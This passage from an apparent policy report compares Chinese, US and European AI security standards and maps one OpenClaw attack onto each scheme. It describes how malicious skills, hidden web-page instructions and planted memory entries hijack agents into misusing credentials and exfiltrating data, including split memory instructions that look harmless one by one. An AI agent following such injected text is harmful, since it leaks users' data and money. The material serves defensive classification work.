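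The answer may reasonably depend on who is asking. Maria needs to know what she could lose, while a regulator needs to know what could happen to all the shops together. Quoting the grade without saying which of the two it measures causes problems.

### The draft grading standard

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classification and grading. Its secretariat issued the draft for comment on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, published by the business advisory firm Dezan Shira & Associates, describes a two-step method.

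The assessor first classifies the application by its setting (such as finance, healthcare or education), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its capabilities, including how independently the system acts. The assessor then grades the application by how likely the risks are and how much harm they would do. An appendix lists the risks to consider, including risks to computer systems, the physical world and people's thinking.

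The draft's five levels are the same as the framework's, apart from differences in translation, but the factors have changed more. The draft's three dimensions include the type of task but not scale, though scale could still count towards severity. The draft would partly settle the argument over whether Maria's assistant is office software, because the assessor would also have to record that it makes payments autonomously.

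When more than one risk level could apply, the product gets the highest one. If the assistant's summaries pose a low risk but its payments pose a major one, the whole product is graded "major". This prevents a dangerous function from being hidden among several safe ones, as it could be with an average. But it gives the supplier a reason to split the product in two or to leave scenarios that would raise its grade out of the assessment.

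Likelihood is as hard to judge as scale. An assessor who uses CAISI's hijacking rate for published attacks might reach a different level from one who uses its much higher rate for new attacks.

The closing date for comments is uncertain. China Briefing gives it as 13 September 2027 and takes the 14-month window as a sign that the committee expects a lot of input. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date and lists the consultation as open. 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, so 2027 may be a mistake that both publications copied.

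A grade under the draft has no legal consequences of its own, but China Briefing expects grades to have consequences in practice. Regulators could attach stricter filing or licensing rules to the higher levels, and state-owned companies could ask for a grade when they invite bids. China Briefing advises companies to design products with a target level in mind, because changing a finished product to lower its grade would cost more. A payment agent, for example, might be given a lower spending limit or need more approvals.

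TC260 is also adding detail for particular sectors. In July 2026 it called for organisations to help draft security documents on AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The finance document could settle some of the questions about Maria's assistant if it covers a shop's bookkeeping software.

### Thirty-one risks in what a model produces

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services, such as chatbots, that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. TC260 proposed it, and the drafters included Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

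An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
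| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine |

Almost all of these describe something wrong with the content, whatever the cause. A defamatory answer counts the same whether a user tricked the model into it or the model made it up on its own. NIST's taxonomy would cover only the first case.

### How a service passes

Before testing a service, assessors prepare a keyword library and a list of questions. The library needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so assessors choose most of the entries themselves.

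The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Two further banks must have at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains legitimate questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and ethnic groups. Without the last bank, a developer could do well by making the model refuse anything sensitive. Assessors update all three banks at least monthly.

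| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

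Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. That rule and the 90% pass mark are among the standard's main requirements. The other pass marks appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

The 90% applies to the model's output before any other software filters it. A provider therefore can't reach 90% by blocking bad answers. It may still use filters in the finished service, so the results may overstate how much harmful content reaches users.

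The pass mark also combines all 31 risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 20 on privacy. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that revealed private information in all ten would lose only one percentage point and could still pass. A separate score for each risk would show this failure, but assessors would need more privacy questions to make the privacy score reliable.

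### Injection without a pass mark

GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to continuously monitor model inputs to prevent "injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". They must also check models for backdoors and audit the development software they use, which could catch some supply-chain attacks.

There is no minimum success rate for resisting injection. An assessor looks for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks, and logs, so a company with thorough records could pass even if its detector is weak.

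The gap is wider for agents. In the theft of Maria's invoices, a tester who read only the assistant's summary of her inbox would find nothing wrong. The theft resembles risks on the list because it violates someone's privacy or business interests, but assessors would have to inspect the assistant's actions as well as its words to detect it. TC260 has since written separate documents for agents.

### How voluntary is a recommended standard?

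GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but many public chatbot providers would find it hard to ignore. The Standardization Administration of China aims it mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and intends it to support the official filing and registration of those services. Companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the Cyberspace Administration by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing. Consultants reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with each filing.

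Enforcement may be uneven. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Some of those measures require developers to get consent before using personal information in training data and to respect intellectual property. Compliance is difficult to verify across billions of web pages, and much harder to check than a chatbot's answers.

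## China's 2026 security rules for AI agents

Chinese authorities issued or began work on most of their rules for agents between March and July 2026. The first dealt with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Dutch data protection authority had warned against in February, and later ones dealt with agents in general. Only one document, a mandatory national standard still being drafted, would bind companies directly. The rest are warnings, voluntary guides and a statement of government policy.

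| Document | Issued by | Latest status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk alert on OpenClaw | CNCERT, the emergency response centre | Published 10 March | Advice |
| Guide to deploying and using agents | TC260 | Draft 31 March, final 1 July | Voluntary |
| Guide to OpenClaw-type agents | AIIA, an industry alliance | Published 10 April | Voluntary |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | Three government bodies | Published 8 May | Government policy |
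| Guides to agent interaction and AI browsers | TC260 | Drafts 29 July, comments closed 12 August | Voluntary |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Cyberspace Administration | Project approved in July | Mandatory once in force |

### The March warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw controls a computer to carry out tasks that the user describes in everyday language. By early March it was popular in China, where the main cloud platforms offered one-click installation. CNCERT issued its alert on 10 March. Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry dates the alert to 12 March, but that must be too late, because Liao and Chen (2026) reported it on 11 March in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*.

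CNCERT mainly objected to OpenClaw's combination of wide permissions and weak default settings. OpenClaw could read the computer's files and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys), call outside services and install extensions, according to GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center issues a security risk warning for OpenClaw* (2026). An attacker who found one way in could therefore take over the whole machine. CNCERT also warned about prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and exposed data. *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), a summary by Thailand's response centre, ThaiCERT, mentions passwords and confidential business data as possible losses, and finance and energy as sectors at risk.

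A Chinese university put out a longer list in its own notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("Advice on using OpenClaw safely"), which describes OpenClaw's permissions in much the same words as CNCERT. It has five risks:

- **Exposure to the internet.** Older versions accepted connections from any network by default instead of only from the user's own computer. Monitoring had found more than 340,000 exposed copies worldwide.
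- **Prompt injection.** A web page with hidden instructions could make OpenClaw run harmful commands.
- **Hallucination and mistakes.** OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete or send out emails, business data or passwords. The university thought this likelier with small or old models.
- **Poisoned skills.** Some skills steal keys or install a backdoor.
- **Fraudulent installers.** People were advertising paid installation on social media, and a dishonest installer could plant malicious software from the start.

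The last risk has no heading of its own in the American or European schemes. It would probably count as a supply-chain attack, but the risk comes from a person hired to set up the software, so checking the software's source would not help.

Other Chinese bodies followed CNCERT within days. A vulnerability platform at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published six dos and six don'ts on 11 March, and a national centre for cybersecurity notices issued a warning on 13 March. Cui Jia (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China released joint guidelines on 22 March for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* reports that the guidelines told ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated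 device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one).

That advice protects the files on the user's main computer. It does much less for someone like Maria, whose assistant needs access to her inbox and bank account to be useful. A hijacker could misuse both just as easily if the assistant ran on a separate machine.

### TC260's guide to deploying and using agents

TC260 published a draft practice guide on 31 March, three weeks after CNCERT's alert. It covers open-source, "OpenClaw class" agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) describes the draft as advice to organisations whose users install OpenClaw, and warns of the "shadow agent", which staff run without their employer's approval. An employer can't limit the permissions of software it doesn't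 know about, so it has to find these agents first.

TC260 took comments until 15 April and issued the final guide on 1 July. The clearest change is that the final version covers agents based on large models in general, as Digital Policy Alert's *China* timeline shows, and its title no longer names OpenClaw. This was sensible, since OpenClaw had already changed its name twice, from Clawdbot and Moltbot, and rival products have the same weaknesses. TC260 wrote the final guide for individuals as well as organisations, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

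The guide covers the stages of assessment, preparation, deployment, use and suspension, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). Under the guide, users should assess an agent's security before using it. USITO translates the last stage as "decommissioning", which suggests permanent removal more than a temporary stop.

ETSI's life-cycle standard is mainly for people who design and develop systems, whereas TC260's guide starts when someone is deciding whether to use an existing agent. A company that buys an agent from a developer who follows ETSI's standard could use TC260's guide for the rest of the agent's life cycle.

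Practice guides are not binding, so MLex's report that the guide "requires" a security assessment before use is too strong if taken literally. Legal duties come from the laws TC260 refers to, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If a company skipped the assessment and its agent then leaked customers' records, the company could be liable under those laws even if it had never heard of the guide. The guide might still be used in such a case to show what a careful company would have done.

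### Fifty-two checks from an industry alliance

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published a much more detailed guide to OpenClaw-type agents on 10 April (GMT8 Press, *OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide officially released*, 2026). Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote it with seven companies, including Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute. The alliance cannot enforce the guide.

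The term "OpenClaw-type", as Wei and colleagues use it, includes customised versions of OpenClaw and agents that a company builds itself on similar principles. If TC260 used the term in the same way in its draft, changing the title in July may have widened the scope less than it appears.

Wei and colleagues sort risks mainly by the part of the system, or of the organisation running it, where they arise. Six are technical and three concern management:

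| Risk area | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Entry | Someone reaches the agent with a stolen account or token |
| Input | Hidden instructions or planted documents redirect the agent, or the model produces illegal or false content |
| Control | Permissions grow from reading to acting, or an attacker takes over a connected machine |
| Execution | The agent misunderstands its user, repeats an action endlessly or passes a failure on to other agents |
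| Ecosystem | A plug-in, skill or other component is flawed or hostile, or data leaks through it |
| Operations | The logs miss part of what the agent did, so nobody notices an attack or can trace it |
| Compliance | The organisation breaks rules on data, privacy or the registration of models |
| Maintenance | Nobody watches the agent or has a plan for emergencies |
| Personnel | Staff share accounts or turn on powerful permissions carelessly |

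The Chinese rules classify gaps in logging as a risk in their own right, whereas most schemes would treat them as a missing control. This makes some sense for agents, because an agent may call a dozen tools to complete one task, and ordinary logs may record the calls without showing what led to them.

The execution row combines cases that NIST separates. It includes both a payment that the agent makes because it misunderstood Maria, which involves no attacker, and a hijacked agent misleading its neighbours, which involves one. Wei and colleagues recommend human confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. This works in both cases, so someone following their guide may not need the distinction, but an investigator would.

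The guide turns these risks into 52 checks, 22 for the user and 30 for the provider.

**Deployment** has 24 rules. The user grades the intended use by how much harm a mistake could do and whether the agent acts automatically, then lists every network, system, database, interface and tool the agent touches. The provider runs the agent in an isolated environment, limits what it can read and change, and leaves high-risk tools off by default. The provider also sets the agent's permissions, and the user checks them against what the job needs.

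Thirteen of the rules cover **use**. Users should start with few permissions, add more as needed, and review them every month or quarter. A person needs to confirm before the agent transfers money, deletes important files or sends sensitive data outside. Users should also appoint a security administrator who knows how to stop the agent, cancel its credentials and isolate the affected machine. Providers should announce security updates, let users return to an earlier version, and report vulnerabilities to a database at the industry ministry.

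**Retirement** has 15 rules. The user exports any data worth keeping, cancels every key and token, and then tries a cancelled key to check that it fails. Key logs stay on file for at least six months. The provider deletes leftover programs and cloud storage and explains how to withdraw permissions that the user gave through other companies' websites.

The alliance gives this stage far more attention than ETSI does. That emphasis suits agents because they collect credentials. Suppose Maria tries OpenClaw for a month and then deletes it. Deleting the program doesn't cancel the token that gave it access to her mailbox, so anyone who finds a copy of the token may still be able to read her mail.

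The guide is weaker on memory. Under its one check for memory, providers should limit what an agent stores, mask sensitive details and delete old entries to prevent leaks from past conversations. The check does not address false entries, such as a false bank account number in Maria's supplier notes. Regular deletion might happen to remove the number before the next payment. The advice to confirm transfers would protect her more reliably, but only if she compared the number with an old invoice.

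A small shop like Maria's would also struggle to follow all of these rules. Wei and colleagues distinguish individuals from companies but not large companies from small ones, and Maria would have to do the security administrator's job herself.

### When level 5 is good

Another Chinese guide, from June 2026, grades the protection of assistant-type agents from L1 to L5. Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, produced it with CAICT and others. According to Cao and Xiang (曹, 向, 2026) in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, L1 is basic protection that meets minimum rules, L4 adds protection for agents that work together across systems and organisations, and L5 is layered protection that can resist advanced, persistent attackers.

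A high level on this scale means that a product is well defended, whereas a high grade on TC260's five-grade risk scale means that an application could do great harm. A payment agent could reasonably rate high on both. A buyer who sees only "level 5" in an advertisement can't tell which scale it refers to.

The June guide sets requirements for each step of an agent's work: input, perception, decisions, memory, tools, execution and collaboration. Unlike Wei and colleagues, it requires stored memories to be protected against tampering, which addresses Maria's false bank number more directly. A human must always review money operations in financial services. Assessors check documents and configurations and run penetration tests, in which a tester attacks the product.

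Xinhuanet also has a commercial interest in part of the guide's advice. The guide stresses the value of an authoritative source of knowledge for agents and recommends Xinhua news material as one. This is a reason to judge that recommendation separately, but it doesn't make the security advice wrong.

### From users to suppliers

On 29 July, TC260 published two more draft practice guides, one on security when agents interact and the other on AI browsers. According to USITO (2026), they are for providers of AI browsers, agent services and tools. TC260's earlier July guide, on deployment, was for people who run agents, so the new drafts extend its guidance to the companies that supply them.

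Interaction needs separate attention because even a well-configured agent can trust the wrong partner. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks an agent with few permissions and uses other agents' trust in it to reach more powerful ones. Maria could restrict her own assistant carefully and still lose money if it acted on a message from a supplier's hijacked agent. She can't inspect that agent, but its provider and the company whose tool connects the two agents can.

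TC260 closed the consultation on 12 August, and Digital Policy Alert lists the interaction draft as awaiting the results. Its entry for the draft covers many types of business, including cloud services, telecoms and online shopping platforms.

This consultation and the one on OpenClaw each lasted about two weeks. NIST is allowing more than five weeks for comments on its new draft taxonomy, and the enquiry on the European draft standard prEN 18282 took two months. Short consultations let TC260 respond while a product is still spreading, but they leave little time for a foreign company to translate a draft, consult its engineers and reply in Chinese.

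### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission (which handles economic planning) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The document sets out policy for officials to carry out, and much of it promotes the use of agents in factories, farms, hospitals and government offices.

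The government wants agents to spread quickly. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites a national target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027. The official also says that agents' autonomy and high permissions bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

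The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This differs from the American and European approaches. The definition doesn't mention language models, so a robot could qualify. The three bodies also discuss robots that clean shops and deliver goods. Nor does the definition depend on what the agent can change in the outside world, which was CAISI's test when it asked for evidence on agent security.

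The definition lists five abilities but does not make clear whether an agent needs all of them. If it does, an email assistant that keeps no memory after each task might not count, even though it can send mail and pay bills. The definition also sets no threshold for "autonomous". A binding standard that borrowed the definition would need to settle both points.

### Who decides, the user or the agent?

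Article 6 divides decisions into three kinds: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Even for the last kind, users keep the right to know and to make the final decision, and an agent must stay within what its user has authorised.

The three bodies don't specify which decisions belong to which kind. Geopolitechs expects product features to become regulatory questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans. Article 6 is better read as a plan to answer these questions.

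A sensible division might let only Maria change a supplier's bank details and require her approval for payments above €500, while the assistant could pay smaller invoices from known suppliers by itself. It isn't obvious what "final say" would mean for those smaller payments. Maria could exercise it in advance by setting the limit, or the assistant could wait an hour before paying so that she had time to cancel. A right to object afterwards wouldn't help much, because bank transfers are hard to reverse.

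The American definition of a "control incident" depends on where the agent's instructions came from, a problem that Article 6 avoids. Under Article 6, an assistant that forwards Maria's invoices without permission has exceeded its authority, whether it did so because of a stranger's email or through its own mistake.

### Threats in the Opinions

Articles 8 to 10 divide security risks into three groups, much as TC260's framework sorts risks by origin. The first group is risks inside the agent, including data poisoning, privacy leaks, system vulnerabilities and tampering with algorithms. The second is supply chain risks, for which the three bodies want better management of models, extension tools and connections to other software. The third is the use of agents for crime, such as automated attacks and online fraud.

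"Supply chain" here has a meaning close to OWASP's, whereas in 2024 TC260 used the term for foreign export restrictions. Hostile code in Maria's calendar tool would now be classified under "supply chain", where a Western reader would expect to find it.

Translators disagree about the last risk in the first group. Geopolitechs has "loss of operational control", while appsecadventures' blog post *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) has "operational instability", which could mean only that an agent crashes. The Cyberspace Administration's own list of risks includes agents whose behaviour is out of control (行为失控), which supports Geopolitechs' version.

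The same kind of doubt affects Article 3, in which the three bodies support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and "public security". The second translation has "public safety", which suggests services such as firefighting rather than the police. A later article on the same subject mentions disaster relief, workplace safety and rescue as well as security patrols, so the wider reading is probably right. The list omits finance, though an agent that handles money can do a lot of damage.

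TC260 had links to all four sectors before the Opinions appeared. *网络安全标准实践指南* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), a draft TC260 guide on AI applications from January, lists research or data centres for broadcasting, transport, health and emergency management among its drafters, along with two large banks. TC260's AI security working group met again on 18 July, and AI security standards for six fields were due to go out for comment, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026). Those standards cover AI in general and are separate from mandatory standards for agents.

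### Do companies have to register their agents?

Some accounts of the Opinions give the impression that stricter requirements already apply in certain sectors. According to the blog post with the second translation, finance, healthcare, government and the judiciary "face stricter filing, testing, and certification requirements", where filing means registering a product with the authorities.

Under Article 11, the Cyberspace Administration and other regulators will decide where companies in "sensitive sectors and key industries" may use agents, and will apply filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing laws and standards. The article doesn't name the sectors or give a deadline, form or penalty. Article 12 describes certification as a service that the government wants to encourage.

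The list of sectors seems to have come from a commentary by Geopolitechs, which the blog post links to. Geopolitechs predicted that agents for financial risk control, medical diagnosis, government approvals and court work would "likely" face much stricter rules. That is a reasonable guess, but the blog post left out "likely". The Opinions do mention all four sectors, but later, in the part about where the government would like to see more agents.

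For low-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, Article 11 relies on companies' own compliance tests, information reporting, management by the platforms that distribute agents, and industry self-regulation. Whether Maria's assistant counts as office software is as debatable here as under TC260's grading method.

In December, China was still working out the filing of agents. The country's new five-year plan for information technology calls for improving how agents are assessed and filed, Zhao Jingwu writes in a *Legal Daily* (法治日报) commentary, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026). Zhao thinks security can't be left to companies and users as a private matter, because agents can search for weaknesses and write phishing emails without tiring, so attacks take less effort while defenders still depend on people.

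An agent may have to comply with other rules in the meantime. For example, a public chatbot that needs to register under China's rules for generative AI is still subject to those rules if it gains the ability to book hotels.

Companies have acted on the Opinions' call for self-regulation. Cui Shuang (崔, 2026) reported in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 16 other organisations launched a convention on agents in November 2026, with eight commitments. They promise to develop risk assessment, monitoring and emergency shut-offs, and to share information about threats. On supply chains, they say they will "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, which would be hard to enforce. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Cui Shuang that connections between agents from different companies were still in technical trials, so part of the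 convention covers products that barely exist yet.

### The mandatory standard

In July 2026, the Standardization Administration approved a project (plan number 20263116-Q-252) for a mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. Yi Xin's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) describes the standard as the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. The Cyberspace Administration is in charge of it. China Mobile, CNCERT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (TC260's secretariat) are leading the drafting.

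The standard will cover agent products and services for the public. Yi names four threats that prompted it: leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. The drafters are supposed to turn broad security principles into requirements that a laboratory can test. Regulators could then use the test results to decide which products may enter the market.

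Article 3 of the Opinions supported mandatory standards in only four sectors, but this standard would apply to consumer agents in any sector, including Maria's assistant. It apparently would not cover an agent that a bank built only for its own staff, for which the bank would have TC260's voluntary guide instead.

Misuse of tools and departures from intent will be the hardest threats to test for. A laboratory can check whether an agent encrypts its stored data, but to find out whether the agent does what its user meant, testers have to choose tasks, and the score may depend heavily on that choice, as it did in CAISI's hijacking tests. Without a pass mark, the requirement could become a paperwork check, like the one for injection attacks in GB/T 45654-2025.

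No public draft appears to have followed by early December. Yi's article is partly a tribute to China Mobile's expertise, so its praise for the standard deserves some caution. OpenClaw will be a difficult case for the drafters because anyone can download it for free and change it, and there may be no seller to hold responsible. The cloud companies that offered one-click installation in March would be easier to identify.

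## One attack labelled under every scheme

OpenClaw is a good test case for the classification schemes because investigators have documented many attacks on it. An attack through a malicious skill is especially hard to classify because it can combine a supply-chain attack, prompt injection, misuse of passwords and memory poisoning. Whoever labels it has to decide where one category ends and the next begins.

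### OpenClaw and its skills

People run OpenClaw on their own computers and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that it gained more than 250,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on GitHub within four months. By April 2026 it was the most active agent framework in the world, according to Wei and colleagues, who used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to AI models.

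OpenClaw began as a hobby project and did not have extensive security testing before its release. In late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. IMDA notes that newer versions fix many of these but that people keep finding more.

Many users add skills from ClawHub, the public registry. The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and delivered a program that steals data from Apple computers.

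These totals depend on what a scanner looks for. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that compared three scanning tools on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. More than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious set off only one tool, and 0.69% set off all three. One tool mainly searches for bundled malware, while another checks what a skill's text might lead an agent to do. The tools therefore define a malicious skill differently, much as the standards bodies define threats differently.

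### The attack in five steps

The American non-profit MITRE (2026) maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and technique (how they do it). In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw. In one, researchers shared a skill containing a hidden prompt that let them run code on a user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in an API to get the skill more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

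That was a demonstration, and it stopped before any theft. A complete attack on Maria, if she ran OpenClaw on the shop's computer, could have five steps:

1. Maria downloads a bookkeeping skill from a public registry.
2. Text inside the skill redirects her agent to the attacker's task.
3. The agent uses passwords or keys it has stored to get into her other accounts.
4. The agent sends her data to the attacker.
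5. The agent saves the attacker's instructions in its memory, where they survive a restart.

This sequence combines several documented cases. MITRE notes that code run through the skill could steal credentials and data. MITRE's evidence for lasting control comes from a different attack, in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to plant instructions in OpenClaw's future system prompts.

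The last step can work even against models that are highly resistant to a single injected prompt. In tests by Tan and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues summarise, attacks that planted a lasting backdoor over several steps succeeded against such models 95.5% of the time. Existing defences did not track where the text in the agent's sensitive configuration files had come from.

### The labels

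The table compares NIST's final taxonomy of March 2025, OWASP's agent list and ETSI's EN 304 223 (both December 2025), Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, and TC260's July 2026 guide to deploying and using agents. Only the Act is law, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet and probably would not cover Maria's agent. The Act's column therefore shows only which of its terms would fit the attack.

The coding is the author's own. A label is specific if the document names the step, or something very close to it, as a threat. It is general if the step falls within a broader category or under a duty that covers that part of the system. A broad duty to resist attacks does not count, because it would fill every cell.

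| Step | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP agent list | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Article 15(5) | TC260 guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill comes from a public registry | General: supply-chain attacks | Specific: ASI04, supply chain | General: Principle 7, supply chain | None | General: deployment |
| Text redirects the agent | Specific: NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | Specific: ASI01, goal hijack | Specific: indirect prompt injection | General: model evasion | General: operation |
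| Agent uses stored credentials | General: integrity violation | Specific: ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | General: provision 5.1.2-6, permissions | None | General: operation |
| Data leaves the machine | Specific: NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources | General: ASI02, tool misuse | General: Principle 5, protecting assets | General: confidentiality attack | General: operation |
| Altered memory keeps the compromise alive | General: NISTAML.015 | Specific: ASI06, memory poisoning | None | None | General: operation |
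| **Specific / general / none** | **2 / 3 / 0** | **4 / 1 / 0** | **1 / 3 / 1** | **0 / 2 / 3** | **0 / 5 / 0** |

TC260's marks are provisional. USITO describes the guide by stage, so the table shows only the stage at which each attack step would come up. If the guide also names hostile skills or poisoned memory as threats, some of these marks should be specific. Other Chinese documents do name hostile skills. The guide by Wei and colleagues, for example, puts them under "ecosystem" risks.

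OWASP's list fits this attack best, as expected of a list written for agents. NIST finished its taxonomy nine months before OWASP's list, and the November 2026 draft of the taxonomy's successor could change some of the general marks to specific ones.

A different malicious skill would also change the scores. In another study that Zheng and colleagues summarise, Dong and colleagues built one that traps OpenClaw in repeated checks, making it use six to seven times as many tokens as normal. The victim pays for the extra computing, but the attacker need not steal anything. No heading on OWASP's agent list covers running up a bill, although "unbounded consumption" on its list for language models does. NIST could call the attack an availability breakdown if the checks stopped Maria from using her agent.

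### Cells that could go another way

Maria chose to install the skill, so its text might look like her own instruction. NIST would still call this an indirect injection because an outsider wrote the text. Some malicious skills also contain ordinary malware, which can steal files without redirecting the model. NIST's taxonomy leaves that kind of attack to conventional cybersecurity, while ASI04 would still cover the malware's delivery through the skill.

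ETSI's mark for the redirected agent is generous because it relies on the standard's introduction. If only the provisions counted, the mark would be "none" and ETSI would have no specific labels, since its requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is too broad to count under the rule used here.

The AI Act's cell for altered memory could change in the other direction. The Act describes data poisoning as an attack on training data, and Maria's agent does not train on its notes. prEN 18282 defines data poisoning more broadly, to include data that a running system retrieves. The cell would become "general" under that definition, but the standard is still a draft, and the table follows the Act.

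OWASP's list for agents has no heading for information theft, so the step where data leaves the machine is hard to label. Tool misuse fits because the agent sends the data with a legitimate tool. An analyst could also choose goal hijack, since OWASP's main example of it, EchoLeak, ends with stolen emails. OWASP's list for language models has a closer match, "sensitive information disclosure", so a company using both lists could give every step a specific label.

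NIST's privacy label and integrity label are also hard to separate. An agent that logs in to Maria's cloud storage has compromised a connected resource in the everyday sense. But NIST uses that label, NISTAML.039, for attacks on privacy, so the table applies it only when her data leaves.

An attacker can also spread the altered memory over several entries. In an example from IMDA, one stored instruction tells the agent to gather financial data in one place for efficiency, and another tells it to copy any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Each looks harmless by itself. When the agent later prepares a financial report, it follows both instructions and leaks the data. The poisoning and the theft are separate rows in the table, but an investigator might find no clear evidence of the poisoning until the theft has occurred.

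### Why matches are rarely one to one

NIST's code for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears in two rows, opposite OWASP's entries for goal hijack and memory poisoning. A company that converted its OWASP records to NIST codes could file both attacks under that code. If someone later converted the records back, a case of memory poisoning might be labelled as a goal hijack, and the records would no longer show that the attacker's instructions were still in the agent's memory.

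One NIST code can match several OWASP entries, and one OWASP entry can match several NIST codes. OWASP's tool misuse, for example, covers both sending files to an attacker, which NIST puts under privacy, and deleting files, which NIST puts under integrity. Adding rows to a crosswalk would not fix this many-to-many relationship, because NIST sorts by the attacker's goal while OWASP's list mixes routes of attack, actions and effects.

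OWASP's own crosswalk between its agent list and the AIVSS core risks has the same pattern, even though both sides come from one organisation.

MITRE's table for OpenClaw matches weaknesses to techniques and then to protections, and it often lists the same weakness several times. For example, web pages, messages and skills can all inject instructions, and the table lists this weakness under three techniques. Two of them, "prompt smuggling" and "drive-by compromise", are ways of getting in, and the third, prompt injection, is a way of making the agent act once the attacker is in. MITRE also divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms, while OWASP's agent list puts all three under goal hijack.

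A useful crosswalk therefore needs to include the type of each match. "NISTAML.015 includes ASI06" is more informative than an equals sign, because the reader can see that converting back may not recover the original label. Recording which step of the attack each label describes would also help, so that an analyst does not match the way a skill arrived with the harm it did later.

### Controls without labels

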